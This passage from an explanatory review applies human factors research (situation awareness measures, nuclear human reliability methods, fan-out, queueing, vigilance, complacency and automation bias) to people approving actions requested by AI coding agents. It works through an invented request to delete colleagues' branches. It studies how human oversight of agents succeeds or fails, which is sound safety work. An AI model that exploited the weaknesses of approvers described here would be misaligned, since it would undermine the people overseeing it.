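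3. The participant answers a selection of the questions, such as which aircraft are climbing or which two will come too close.
4. The researchers compare the answers with the simulator's record and restart the task.

The score is the percentage of correct answers, usually calculated separately for each question or level. This method doesn't require participants to judge their own awareness or researchers to infer it from the outcome of the task. Critics object that freezing the task disrupts the work and that blanking the screens makes the questions a test of memory.

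An approval step makes the freeze easy, since the agent has already stopped. The researcher could hide the prompt and ask where the command will run, who last worked on the branches, and whether anyone could restore them afterwards. But a question can alert the operator to a risk. An operator asked who else uses the branches will probably reconsider deleting them. Asking after the operator has clicked, but before the result appears, avoids this, although people may then shape their answers to justify the click. The researcher could ask half the participants before the decision and the rest after it. If the first group approved fewer harmful requests, the difference would show how much the questions alone had helped.

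The Situation Present Assessment Method, or SPAM, leaves the participant's displays visible during questioning. Francis Durso and colleagues developed it with air traffic controllers, who don't need to memorise a flight's altitude if they know where to find it. The researcher first signals that a question is waiting, and the participant accepts it when ready. The delay before accepting is a rough measure of workload. The time from hearing the question to giving a correct answer measures awareness, because a participant who knows the answer, or knows where to look, responds quickly.

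To use SPAM at an approval step, the researcher would leave the prompt, the agent's log and the user's own terminal open, ask who last worked on the branches, and time the answer. An operator who looks it up in git and answers correctly after fifteen seconds would do reasonably well on SPAM but fail the same question on SAGAT. SPAM seems the better match for this work, since real operators can look things up before approving. But it measures what people can find when asked, and an operator who scores well might never look anything up without a researcher present. Response times also depend on screen layout and typing speed, so comparing two versions of a prompt is safer than comparing people.

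The Situation Awareness Rating Technique, or SART, asks people to rate themselves. In the full version, they give ten ratings from 1 to 7 after the task. Three concern the demands of the situation (D), such as its complexity. Four concern the attention they could supply (S), such as concentration and spare mental capacity, and three concern their understanding (U), such as the amount and quality of the information they had. The score is:

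SA = U − (D − S)

The score can range from −14 to 46. For example, an operator who glances at the branch prompt, finds it simple and approves it might give ratings that add up to U = 18, D = 5 and S = 14, for a score of 18 − (5 − 14) = 27. A second operator looks into the branches, finds that several belong to other people, and realises how much is still unclear. With U = 11, D = 15 and S = 22, this operator scores 11 − (15 − 22) = 18, which is lower than the careless operator's score.

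Self-rating is the weakest of the three methods because people cannot report gaps they don't know about. The second operator rated their understanding lower because the search had revealed gaps in it. SART also mixes understanding with workload, so two people with the same score may differ widely in how well they understand the situation. And people who rate themselves afterwards are likely to be influenced by the outcome, which nearly always is good, or seems good, at an approval prompt.

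Self-ratings measure confidence, which is useful alongside an objective score. An operator who knows they can't say who owns the branches may ask somebody, while one who is just as uninformed but feels certain will click "yes". A researcher needs both SART and an objective measure like SAGAT to tell these two operators apart.

Researchers can also infer awareness from behaviour, such as where people look or whether they open a file before approving a change to it. Recording this behaviour doesn't interrupt anyone, and a product can collect some of the data in daily use. The records show that a person had access to a fact, which is necessary but far from sufficient for understanding it. Different kinds of measure often agree poorly, so a study that reports "situation awareness" has to specify which measure it used.

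### Does the concept explain anything?

Situation awareness still has no universally accepted definition, according to *State-of-Science*, a review covering individuals, teams and systems, and the topic has been unusually contentious. The psychologist John Flach warned in 1995 that explanations based on the concept could be circular. For example, an investigator might conclude from a pilot's wrong response that the pilot had lost situation awareness, then give that loss as the reason for the response, which explains nothing. People writing about approvals could easily make the same mistake by attributing an operator's approval of a harmful action to a lack of awareness when the approval is the only evidence of that lack.

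Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel went further in 2004 and called situation awareness a folk model. By this they meant an idea that feels familiar, replaces one label with another, gets applied to almost any case, and cannot be proved wrong. They argued that "complacency" has the same faults.

In 2008, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied to these critics, who had also attacked their account of stages and levels of automation. They described situation awareness as a continuing diagnosis of a changing world, and pointed to many experiments that measured it through behaviour, physiology and people's own reports. They also argued that it is distinct from performance, because a person can diagnose a situation correctly and then choose badly. A researcher can therefore measure the diagnosis separately and test whether it predicts the choice.

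A SAGAT score comes from questions about the situation, so it exists whether or not the person goes on to make a mistake. This answers the circularity objection wherever someone takes the measurement. The theory can also be proved wrong, because it would count against the theory if such scores never predicted decisions. The objection still holds when an investigator has no measurement and reasons backwards from the outcome, as often happens after an accident.

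How well awareness predicts performance is less certain than its defenders have suggested. The National Academies committee cites a meta-analysis in which Endsley found 47 studies, from a range of fields, where awareness predicted performance. Jonathan Bakdash and colleagues objected in 2020 that the analysis had counted only positive, statistically significant correlations. This selection guarantees that the measures will appear predictive and inflates the average strength of the relationship. Awareness may still predict performance, but the objection means that a good awareness score can't replace counting how many harmful actions a person approves.

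A different criticism, from Neville Stanton and colleagues, is that awareness in complex work belongs to the whole system of people and equipment, with each part holding some of the information and passing it on when another part needs it. They study recordings of real work and map who had access to which knowledge at each moment, without freezing anything. In the branch case, git records who wrote each branch, the agent has read the list, and a colleague knows that the server has the only copy of a half-built feature. Together they have all the information needed to prevent the loss, but the operator has almost none of it. On this view, the fault is in how information is passed between the parts of the system. A sensible remedy would be a message to the colleague, because training the operator could not supply what the colleague knows.

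Endsley attributed the criticisms of her model to misreadings in *Situation Awareness Misconceptions and Misunderstandings* (2015), and compared the model with newer competing models, including the distributed one. She denied that her model is confined to what happens inside a person's head. Some critics were unconvinced, noting that her diagram still reduces the environment to a single arrow. Wickens (2015), in *Situation Awareness*, strongly endorsed the concept's practical value and agreed with her list of fallacies, and pointed out how hard the third level is. Flach (2015), in a commentary also titled *Situation Awareness*, saw a deeper disagreement between those who study the structures of the mind and those who study how a mind adapts to the demands of a situation.

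For an approval step, the two sides disagree less than their language suggests. Endsley has long defined a team's awareness as the degree to which every member has the awareness their responsibilities require. If the operator has to make the decision, it isn't enough for the agent to have read the authors' names. Endsley's approach lists the information that should have reached the operator, and Stanton's adds a way to find out where it stopped. Hildebrandt (2026), in *Governing the Transition to Action*, draws on both to derive ten requirements for AI decision support in safety-critical work, and evidently does not find them incompatible.

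The critics' objection to treating people as components is harder to accommodate. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, argue that designers plan for work as they imagine it, and that systems function because people adapt when reality differs. They cite operating-room staff who had to reconfigure a new monitoring display before every procedure to make it usable, and came to call the result the "normal" screen. Operators of agents may adapt in similar ways. An operator who copies the whole project to another disk before each session could answer every SAGAT question about the branches wrongly and still lose nothing. A researcher who scored only the answers would rate this person among the worst operators, so a study also has to record the precautions people take outside the approval prompt.

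### Using the concept in a study of approvals

The levels are most useful for writing down, before anyone sees an operator's answer, what the operator has to know about a particular request. They also help distinguish misses that look identical in a log. Suppose 40 operators receive the branch prompt and 30 approve it. Questioning those 30 immediately afterwards shows that 22 did not know whose branches they were deleting, while 8 knew and approved anyway. Naming the authors in the prompt might have stopped many of the 22. The other 8 already had that information, so a designer would have to find out why they approved in order to change their answer. Perhaps they thought their colleagues had copies, or wanted to finish the task quickly.

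## Models of the time a judgement needs and the time available

Once a researcher has written down what an operator has to know about a request, they can estimate how long it takes to find out. The simplest model divides that estimate by the time the situation allows:

time ratio = time required ÷ time available

The operator cannot finish if the ratio of time required to time available is above 1. Suppose a newcomer to the team needs 10 seconds to recall what the agent was doing, 10 to read the branch command, 100 to look up whose branches these are and whether they hold unmerged work, and 60 to find out what the server backs up, which adds up to three minutes. The ratio is 0.75 if the newcomer has to leave for a meeting in four minutes, and 1.5 if they have to leave in two.

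The time needed and the time available are both uncertain. The person who maintains the server might need five seconds, and anyone can lower the ratio of time needed to time available by not looking up the backups. The time available can be measured by how long the agent will wait or by how much time the user has. If the agent will wait all day, the ratio is close to zero, but a user with 200 requests to answer in one hour has 18 seconds for each, which gives a newcomer who needs three minutes a ratio of 10.

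Times also vary from one occasion to the next, so a better model treats them as ranges and estimates how often the time required will exceed the time available. An operator who is comfortably within the limit on average will still run out of time on the hardest requests, which may well include the harmful ones.

### Error rates from nuclear control rooms

Nuclear engineers have gone furthest in converting time into a probability of error. In human reliability analysis, they estimate how often people will fail at a task and use the figure to calculate the risk from the whole plant. Sandia National Labs' 1983 *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications* sets out the best-known method, THERP (Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction). THERP's standard diagnosis curve shows, over the time since alarms signalled a single abnormal event, the probability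 that the control-room crew as a whole has not yet worked out what is wrong.

| Minutes since the alarm | Probability of no correct diagnosis |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.1 |
| 20 | 0.01 |
| 30 | 0.001 |
| 60 | 0.0001 |
| 1,500 (about a day) | 0.00001 |

Between 10 and 30 minutes, the probability falls tenfold with every extra ten minutes. The values are medians with wide margins, and at 20 minutes the plausible range is 0.001 to 0.1.

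SPAR-H (Standardized Plant Analysis Risk-Human) is a simplified descendant of THERP that replaces the clock with a comparison between the time available and the time a diagnosis normally takes. In the worksheets that the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, uses in a training course, the analyst starts from a failure probability of 0.01 and multiplies it by eight factors:

P(failed diagnosis) = 0.01 × time × stress × complexity × experience × procedures × ergonomics × fitness for duty × work processes

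Each factor is 1 under normal conditions. The time factor has five settings:

| Time available | Effect on the probability |
|---|---|
| Inadequate | Failure is certain |
| Barely adequate (two-thirds of the normal time or less) | × 10 |
| Normal | × 1 |
| Extra (up to twice the normal time, and over 30 minutes) | × 0.1 |
| Expansive (over twice the normal time, and over 30 minutes) | × 0.01 |

For the branch deletion, assume that the newcomer's three minutes is the normal time and that the other seven factors stay at 1. The probability of a wrong judgement is then 0.01 if the newcomer spends three minutes on the request and 0.1 at two minutes. Sixteen seconds is clearly inadequate, so failure is certain. But for the same sixteen-second click, an analyst who went by how long the agent is prepared to wait would choose "expansive" and get 0.0001. The estimate therefore depends on whether the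 analyst enters the time the operator has or the time the operator spends.

The other factors can matter as much as time. A missing or misleading display multiplies the probability by 50, which at normal speed raises it to 0.5. When three or more factors are unfavourable, simple multiplication can produce impossible results. A hurried newcomer (10) with little experience (10) and a poor display (10) would have a failure probability of 10. SPAR-H then uses a correction, in which M is the product of all the factors:

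P = 0.01 × M ÷ (0.01 × (M − 1) + 1)

With M = 1,000, this gives 0.91.

The worksheets also adjust for errors that follow one another. If the same people have just failed at a related task, at about the same time and place, the worksheets treat the next failure as certain. Under this severe rule, an operator who misreads the agent's plan and then receives ten requests that carry it out is counted as certain to misjudge all ten. The worksheets treat a different person who checks soon afterwards as moderately dependent, with a failure probability of (1 + 6P) ÷ 7, where P is the probability that this person would fail working alone. If each of two reviewers would miss 10% of harmful requests working alone, the second misses 23% of those the first missed. Together they let through 2.3% of harmful requests, more than twice the 1% that independent reviewers would.

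These percentages are not valid error rates for approvals, because they describe trained crews who work from written emergency procedures, respond to alarms that usually have a real cause, and know that a wrong diagnosis could damage a reactor. A developer approving a git command may work under none of these conditions. The timescales also differ, since the THERP curve gives a crew no chance of a diagnosis in the first minute, while people often judge an approval prompt correctly in far less time.

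The values are also uncertain in nuclear power, the field they were developed for. The NRC acknowledges that many conventional methods "were not developed with a strong data basis", and that the resulting uncertainties are occasionally large enough to affect its decisions. Boring and Blackman's 2007 paper *The Origins of the SPAR-H Method's Performance Shaping Factor Multipliers* traces the sources of the multipliers, which the method's main documentation does not clearly explain. Most of them derive from THERP, so agreement between the two methods is not independent support for either. The general pattern is more credible than the numbers. Failure becomes much more likely once people have less time than the task normally takes, and each further increase in available time reduces the probability of failure by a smaller absolute amount.

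One time model does have measurements behind it. In the 1980s the Electric Power Research Institute, the power industry's research body, timed crews from six US nuclear plants in simulators and collected more than 1,000 data points. The resulting formula needs only the time window (W), the median time that crews take to respond (M) and the spread of their times (σ):

P(no response in time) = 1 − Φ(ln(W ÷ M) ÷ σ)

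Here Φ is the share of a normal distribution below a given value. The average σ is 0.7 for boiling-water reactor crews who should act as soon as a cue appears. At that value, half the crews miss a window equal to the median time, about 16% miss one twice as long, and about 6% miss one three times as long. In 2017, the NRC published a method that also models uncertainty in time.

The Institute's formula predicts whether a crew will respond, not whether the response will be correct. This limitation matters little in a control room, where the usual danger is that nobody acts before the deadline, but it matters more at an approval prompt, where the danger is a quick response. The Institute also found its time curve too optimistic for tasks without a serious time limit, and developed a second method for them based on possible causes of failure. Analysts ask whether the information was missing,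 unnoticed, misread or misleading, and whether the operator skipped or misinterpreted a step in the procedure. When an agent waits for approval, this method is much more suitable than any time curve. Its categories resemble Endsley's list of awareness errors.

### One operator and several agents

When an operator supervises several machines, the time available for one depends on how much the others need. Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich, computer scientists at Brigham Young University, proposed a measure for this in 2003, while studying people who direct teams of robots. Fan-out is the number of machines that one person can keep working:

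fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

Neglect time is how long a machine works acceptably without attention, and interaction time is how long a person needs to get it going again. If an agent works for three minutes between requests and the operator takes 30 seconds to answer, fan-out, the number of agents one operator can handle, is 180 ÷ 30 + 1 = 7, because six others can work while one waits for an answer.

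This assumes that the machines are alike, that they take turns neatly and that the operator instantly notices and understands each one's need. Mary Cummings and Paul Mitchell relaxed the last two assumptions in 2008, in a study of people controlling several uncrewed aircraft. They added the time a vehicle spends in a queue behind others, and the time it waits because the operator has lost awareness and doesn't realise that it needs help:

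fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + queueing time + waiting time from lost awareness) + 1

If each agent in the example also waits 20 seconds in a queue and 40 seconds before the operator notices it, fan-out falls from 7 to 3. In Cummings and Mitchell's data, adding waiting times to the model cut the predicted number of aircraft one operator could control by up to 67%, and the operator's loss of situation awareness caused most of the delay. Even under management by exception, where the aircraft rarely needed permission, loss of awareness alone cut the prediction by 36%.

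A prompt that makes a sound or appears on top of other windows should shorten the time an agent waits before the operator notices. But lost awareness also lengthens the interaction itself, because an operator who switches to another agent has to recall what it was doing. Waiting usually does no harm to a coding agent's work except delay it, so an operator who accepts idle agents can safely supervise more of them than the formula allows, though at some point additional agents bring little benefit.

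Suppose an operator supervises six agents that each raise 20 requests an hour, which makes 120 requests an hour, or one every 30 seconds. Utilisation, the share of time the operator is busy, is the number of requests multiplied by the time each takes, divided by the time available. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* reports median times per request of 16.3 seconds with a short conventional prompt and 38.6 seconds with a full log of the agent's earlier steps. At 16.3 seconds each, 120 requests take 1,956 seconds, or 54% of the hour. At 38.6 seconds each, they take 4,632 seconds, or 129% of the hour, so the operator cannot keep up.

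Well before the load reaches 100%, requests start to queue. If they arrive at random and the time each one takes varies widely, a standard result from queueing theory gives the average wait before the operator starts on a request, where u is utilisation:

average wait = time per request × u ÷ (1 − u)

For the same 120 requests an hour:

| Seconds per request | Utilisation | Average wait in the queue |
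|---|---|---|
| 16.3 | 54% | 19 seconds |
| 21 | 70% | 49 seconds |
| 27 | 90% | 4 minutes |
| 38.6 | 129% | Grows without limit |

Going from 21 to 27 seconds, hardly enough time to read another line of output, makes the average wait five times as long.

The last row is somewhat too pessimistic, because an agent that is waiting for an answer can't raise new requests. If each agent works for three minutes between requests, the queue stops growing once enough of them are idle. The operator then answers 93 requests an hour without a break, and the agents complete at most 78% of their intended work. The overload therefore slows the agents and exhausts the operator, and the easiest way to relieve both problems is to spend less time on each request.

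Performance seems to decline well before people run out of time. Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain had 42 US Navy personnel redirect 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles in flight, and reported in 2007 that performance and situation awareness both fell significantly with 16. They proposed 70% utilisation as the threshold above which to expect a serious decline, and noted that air traffic controllers show a similar decline when they handle too many aircraft. The threshold comes from fast-moving tasks that compete for attention, so it is best treated as a warning level for approvals. In the example, 70% utilisation allows about 65 requests an hour at 38.6 seconds each, which is enough for three agents.

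Utilisation measures how busy operators are, but not whether they are learning enough to decide. The operator with the short prompt has a utilisation of 54%, which looks safe by this standard, but in the experiment that supplied the times, people using that prompt approved 55% of the unsafe requests, compared with 32.5% with the log.

### How often to look

An operator who watches an agent without waiting for prompts has to choose when to check on it. In the 1960s the psychologist John Senders worked out how often people must look at an instrument to follow it perfectly, which depends on how fast the reading changes. Sheridan asked in 1970 how often looking is worth the trouble. A look brings the supervisor's picture up to date, but has a cost, and the picture then loses value as the situation changes. If v(t) is the expected value per minute of carrying on with information that is t minutes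 old, and C is the cost of a look, the best interval T gives the highest value of:

average net value = (total of v(t) from 0 to T − C) ÷ T

The result is simplest when the expected loss grows steadily with the age of the information. If each minute since the last look adds a to the loss per minute, the average loss over an interval is aT ÷ 2, the cost of looking is C ÷ T, and their sum is lowest at:

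T = √(2C ÷ a)

In an invented example, a look takes one minute of the operator's time, and a is 0.005. Twenty minutes after a look, the agent is expected to waste 0.1 minutes of work for every minute it runs. The best interval is √400, or 20 minutes, and looking and wasted work then total 6 minutes an hour. Looking every 5 minutes would raise the total to nearly 13 minutes an hour, and looking once an hour would raise it to 10. Because the best interval varies with the square root of a, an agent that goes wrong four times as fast needs checking only twice as often.

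Permission rules stop the agent for approval based on the type of action, regardless of how old the operator's information is. An agent may read files for half an hour without a prompt and then raise five in a minute. The operator can still choose which prompts to study, and the model suggests studying the one that follows a long silence. Plan approval can also be treated as a long interval between looks. Researchers have begun to test when agents should ask for confirmation. The model helps frame that question, but answering it would require real values for C and a.

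Sheridan's model in this simple form has the risk grow at the same rate after every look. Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026), in *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, argue that an agent's errors come in clusters, because a mistaken belief stays in its working context and leads to further mistakes. In one recorded session, a coding agent tried to read a script from the wrong location, although it had already found the right one. Later it reported that a setup step was missing from a file it had inspected, where the step was plainly present. They represent such runs with a Hawkes process, in which each error temporarily raises the rate of later ones:

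current error rate = baseline rate + a fading contribution from each past error

Of the 163 coding sessions, 78 were held out to test the model's predictions. These 78 contained 52 errors. Using the earlier errors improved predictions of when the next would occur. The same was true in a second data set, which had 270 failures in 9,017 decisions. The analyses were exploratory and the labels for the coding errors were provisional, so the evidence that errors cluster is only suggestive.

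Yan and colleagues then modelled a supervisor who can either work alongside the AI and check it or hand over to it completely, with a penalty for each switch. In computer simulations, a policy that took recent errors into account did better than permanent human control or permanent autonomy. This suggests checking an agent more closely for a while after it makes a mistake. In Sheridan's model, an error that temporarily quadruples *a* should halve the interval. But the simulated supervisor sees every error as it happens and becomes safer by making more effort, and a real operator may do neither. An operator who approved the deletion of the branches might learn of the mistake from a colleague the following week, after the period when closer checking was needed.

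### Deciding whether a person should answer at all

Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000) took up a prior question, whether a person or a machine should respond to a possible failure. Their method compares the expected cost of each one's errors. Leaving out the benefits of correct decisions, which one can count as costs avoided, the expected cost per request is:

expected cost = p × miss rate × cost of a miss + (1 − p) × false-alarm rate × cost of a false alarm

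Here p is the prevalence of harmful requests. Prevalence and the time lost to each miss or false alarm are the same whoever decides, so the choice depends on the error rates. In the earlier invented case, 5 in every 1,000 requests are harmful, and the careful operator misses 20% of these and rejects 5% of the harmless ones. Suppose that a miss takes 600 minutes to repair, a false alarm wastes 2 minutes, and an automated reviewer misses 30% of the harmful requests and rejects 1% of the harmless ones.

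| Who decides | Cost of misses | Cost of false alarms | Total, in minutes per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody; everything goes ahead | 3.00 | 0 | 3.00 |
| Automated reviewer | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.92 |
| Careful operator | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.70 |

The operator's total is 0.22 minutes (about 13 seconds) lower than the automated reviewer's, but it leaves out the operator's own time. Adding 38.6 seconds for each request raises it to 1.34 minutes, which is higher than the automated reviewer's total if the reviewer's running cost is negligible. With these error rates, asking a person is worthwhile only when a miss would lose more than about 24 hours of work. This supports Anthropic's practice of reserving human review for high-stakes changes, as long as someone can tell in advance which changes those are.

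The method can also compare combinations. Suppose the automated reviewer sends the operator only the requests it would have rejected, and the operator has the final word. About a quarter of these requests are harmful, compared with 1 in 200 before, and there are so few that the operator's time hardly matters. But if the operator still misses 20% of the harmful requests, some that the machine caught now go ahead. The combined miss rate is 44% and the total loss is 1.33 minutes, which is worse than letting the machine decide alone. An operator might do better by looking harder at flagged requests, but this would have to be measured. The result also assumes that false alarms do little harm. If the reviewer's mistaken refusals stopped people from working for hours, an operator who could overrule them would be much more valuable.

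The largest uncertainty is usually the harm a miss causes, and people may disagree about it because they bear different parts of it. In the branch case, most of the 600 minutes might fall on colleagues. If the operator expects to lose only 30 minutes personally, careful checking saves them 0.12 minutes per request in avoided harm and loses them 0.10 minutes in false alarms. The net gain is about one second, far less than the check takes. An operator who clicks "yes" without reading may therefore be acting sensibly from their own point of view, and warnings about vigilance would do little to change the calculation. Making the operator responsible for the repair or making the check quicker would change it.

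### Time spent without checking

All these models assume that the operator spends the time checking the request. If the operator doesn't, careless approval can score well. An operator who approves every request after two seconds is busy for only four minutes an hour with the six agents. By the fan-out formula, this operator could run 91 agents that each work for three minutes between requests. Queues disappear, no agent stands idle, and every request counts as answered, so the approval system would appear to work extremely well if judged by response times and utilisation.

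The missing quantity is the share of requests that the operator really examines. If unexamined requests are approved by habit, then:

miss rate = share not examined + share examined × miss rate when examined

More time per request can lower only the last term. The operator in the earlier example, who clicks "yes" to 70% of requests without reading them, would let 70% of harmful actions go ahead even if they judged the rest correctly. Simulator studies have measured how long drivers and pilots take to resume control, but studies of approval prompts also need to measure whether the person has started to think about the request at all.

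Conscientious people can also spend the time on a check that cannot reveal the problem. In a November 1991 case from the NRC course, a physicist replaced an absent colleague to give a patient radiation treatment for cancer of the nasal septum. The physicist picked up another patient's chart by mistake from beside the console and entered its values into the machine. The physicist and a doctor then verified that the printout matched the chart and started the treatment. When an observer asked how long it would last, the doctor expected about a minute and a half and the physicist more than 400 seconds. They had carefully compared two copies of the same wrong information. An operator does much the same when checking that the command in the prompt matches the one in the agent's plan.

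## Laboratory experiments on people who monitor automation

Laboratory experiments can count how many of a machine's errors people miss, because the experimenter plants the errors. Misses can't be fully counted in ordinary approvals, where a harmful action may never be discovered. Experiments can also look for causes by changing one condition at a time. But most participants were students who watched simple displays for an hour or two, so the direction of an effect is more likely to carry over to approvals than its size.

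### Out of the loop

Automation puts people "out of the loop" when it takes over direct control of a task. In *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, Kaber and Endsley (1997) apply the term both to people who only watch a machine and to those who "accept or reject the actions of a computer controller". They expect both groups to notice changes late, trust the machine too much, and lose awareness and skill.

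In 1995, Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris had people make a series of car-navigation decisions with different amounts of help from an expert system, a program that recommends choices from stored rules. Some people decided alone, and others received a recommendation. In the remaining conditions, the program acted once the person agreed, acted unless the person vetoed, or did everything itself. The expert system then failed, and everyone had to decide without it.

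People who had left everything to the program now took longer to decide than people who had worked alone. Those who had kept some part in the decisions slowed down less. Automation also lowered situation awareness, but only at level 2. People who used the program could report what was on the screen (level 1) about as well as those who worked alone, but they understood less of what it meant. For approvals, this loss of understanding matters more than the slower decisions, because the operator rarely has to take over the agent's work under time pressure.

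A short period of automation may not harm people's later manual performance. Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, gave 24 adults three simulated flight tasks to do at once: keeping a target centred with a joystick, watching four meters and balancing fuel between tanks. For 18 of them, a computer took over one task for ten minutes and then handed it back, four times. They performed about as well afterwards as before, although groups of six are too small to rule out a modest loss. They were less good at supervising the automation, reporting half of the occasional irregularities that the experimenters had built into the automated joystick task and a quarter of those in the fuel task.

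### Which part of the work to automate

Kaber and Endsley also investigated which parts of a task a computer should take over. They divided the work into monitoring, generating options, selecting one and implementing it, and assigned each part to the person, the computer or both, which gave ten levels of automation. Thirty students then tried to eliminate coloured boxes before the boxes reached the centre of a display. There were too many boxes to eliminate, so the task required a strategy. In some trials the automation handed over control for a minute at a time, and in others the experimenters froze the display and asked SAGAT questions.

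In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (Endsley and Kaber, 1999), the students dealt with the most boxes when they planned the work and the computer helped to carry it out. They dealt with fewer when they and the computer generated options together. They also recovered less well from a failure if the computer had been carrying out the work. But their situation awareness was higher when the computer selected the option, which doesn't fit a simple theory that letting a machine choose makes people less aware.

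By 2014, experiments on degrees of automation had produced several such conflicts. Linda Onnasch and three colleagues combined 18 of the experiments. Few of the original papers reported effect sizes, so the researchers ranked each experiment's conditions on each measure and calculated how closely the ranking followed the degree of automation. A correlation of +1 means the measure always rose with more automation, and −1 means it always fell.

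| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation helped with routine work but hurt recovery from failure. Its effect on awareness is less certain, because two of the 11 experiments found an improvement and four found no effect. Onnasch and colleagues also counted some mistakes, such as following wrong advice, as signs of poor awareness, which comes close to the circular reasoning that Flach warned about.

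The loss was greatest when automation moved from only analysing information to also choosing the action. In six experiments that compared these two kinds of system, the correlation was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for recovery, although only two of the six measured recovery. Onnasch and colleagues think that choosing an action helps people understand the situation, a benefit they lose when the machine chooses.

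A per-action approval prompt falls on the unfavourable side of this line because the agent has already chosen the action. The experiments therefore give some reason to offer the operator several options, as at level 3 of the older scale. However, they tested a different kind of failure, in which the automation broke down completely and people had to do its work. An agent's mistake instead appears as an ordinary proposal. Experiments in nuclear control-room simulators have also challenged the meta-analysis.

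### The vigilance decrement

The psychologist Norman Mackworth began studying long watches during the Second World War, when radar operators on anti-submarine patrols were missing targets. In an experiment published in 1948, people watched a pointer jump round a blank clock face once a second for two hours. They had to press a key whenever it jumped twice the usual distance, which happened occasionally. They missed about 16% of the double jumps in the first half-hour, 26% in the second, and only slightly more than that for the rest of the watch. Later researchers called this fall in detection the vigilance decrement.

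Each hour, 24 of the 3,600 jumps were double jumps, or about 0.7%, close to the 0.5% prevalence in the invented approval case. But the watchers could not look away, because each signal lasted only an instant, whereas an approval request appears on the screen when it needs an answer and stays there. Requests also arrive much more slowly. Raja Parasuraman reported in 1979 that people became worse at telling signals from non-signals during a watch when events came faster than about 24 a minute and they had to compare each one with something held in memory. An operator must also compare each request with remembered intentions, but even the six busy agents in the earlier example raised only two requests a minute.

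People can also miss more signals late in a watch because they have become less willing to report them, even if they can still recognise them. This may well happen with approvals, where refusing takes more effort than accepting. In an experiment with a coding agent, refusals became less frequent over a session.

Psychologists disagree about what causes the vigilance decrement. Some think the task is so monotonous that attention drifts (the underload account). Others think sustained attention uses up mental resources faster than they recover (the depletion account). Joel Warm, Parasuraman and Gerald Matthews defended the depletion account in 2008. They pointed out that people rate these dull tasks as demanding and stressful, and that blood flow to the brain declines along with detection. Blood flow doesn't decline in people who look at the same display with nothing to detect.

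Some of Mackworth's other results are hard to explain by depletion. A telephone message halfway through the watch, asking people to do better, restored their performance for a time, which shouldn't happen if their resources had run out. Telling them after each signal whether they had caught it largely prevented the decline. But harder watching tasks often produce a steeper decline, which is hard to explain by boredom. Depletion and boredom may both contribute.

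Underload and depletion call for different remedies for approval fatigue. If operators are underloaded, a prompt might work better if it required some thought, for example by asking them to pick which server the command will affect. If they are depleted, that question would make the problem worse, and they need fewer requests and more breaks. Mackworth found that performance did not decline when people alternated half-hour watches with half-hour rests, but either account can explain that result.

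A warning just before a signal can also prevent the decrement if people can rely on it. In 2003 Edward Hitchcock and colleagues had people watch a simulated air traffic display for aircraft on a collision course. Detection stayed steady when the warnings were always right. It declined when they were right 80% of the time, declined further at 40%, and ended lowest with no warnings. An approval prompt similarly calls for attention, but if 5 requests in 1,000 are harmful, it is a correct warning of harm only 0.5% of the time.

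### Complacency

In the second experiment of Parasuraman and colleagues' 1992 report, 24 adults performed the same three flight tasks. This time a computer monitored the meters and corrected most malfunctions, and the participants had to catch any it missed. There were 16 malfunctions in every ten minutes. The computer always corrected 14 for some participants and always 9 for others. For the rest, it alternated between 14 and 9 every ten minutes.

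After 40 minutes, people whose automation varied in reliability were catching more than 80% of the malfunctions that the computer missed, while those whose automation had constant reliability caught far fewer. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports the same pattern for 40 participants over four half-hour sessions, with the difference emerging after about 20 minutes. A 2010 review by Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey gives average detection rates of 82% for variable reliability and 33% for constant reliability.

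People monitored constant automation about as poorly when it missed 7 of 16 malfunctions as when it missed 2, so they can't have become careless simply because the machine had an excellent record. The researchers suggest that when a machine behaves consistently, people form a view of it early and then stop revising that view. Near the end, the computer caught no malfunctions for 20 minutes. The group with constant automation improved but still did not catch up with the others.

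For an operator, this suggests that a long run of similar, harmless requests is dangerous in itself. This doesn't mean developers should make their agents less consistent, because the extra failures would be real.

When participants had only the meters to watch, they detected failures very efficiently, whether or not the automation varied. Complacency in these experiments therefore depended on having other work to do, which most users of coding agents also have. If this carries over to approving agents' actions, an operator who answers 20 saved requests in one sitting should catch more of the harmful ones than an operator who answers the same 20 while writing a report. A developer could test this fairly easily by letting agents save their less urgent requests for a single sitting.

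The psychologist Neville Moray objected to calling these misses complacency. A malfunction lasted only ten seconds, so someone who looked at the meters as often as was warranted could still miss it. The experimenters had also told participants to focus on the other two tasks. Moray argued that researchers should first work out how often an ideal observer would look, and call people complacent only if they looked less often than that. Sheridan's model of the best checking interval addresses how often an ideal observer would look.

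Moray's objection is weaker at an approval step, because the request doesn't disappear after ten seconds. But researchers would still have to decide how much checking is enough and whose losses to count.

### Automation bias

In the complacency experiments the computer sometimes failed to act. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick also studied what people do when a computer gives them a wrong instruction. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?*, describes an experiment in which 80 students performed a simplified flight task. They kept a target centred with a joystick, pressed a button when their aircraft passed certain points on a map, and pressed other buttons when a gauge entered its red zone. Half of the students had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do.

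Of the 100 events, the aid handled 88 correctly. It failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for another six. The experimenters told the students that the aid could make mistakes but that the gauges and map were always right. The table shows the average number of correct responses. The last figure in the third row comes from subtracting the other unaided scores from the total.

| Events | With the aid | Without the aid |
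|---|---|---|
| 88 that the aid handled correctly | 83.0 (94%) | 71.9 (82%) |
| 6 that the aid failed to announce | 3.6 (59%) | 5.8 (97%) |
| 6 for which the aid gave a wrong instruction | 2.1 (35%) | About 6 (100%) |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

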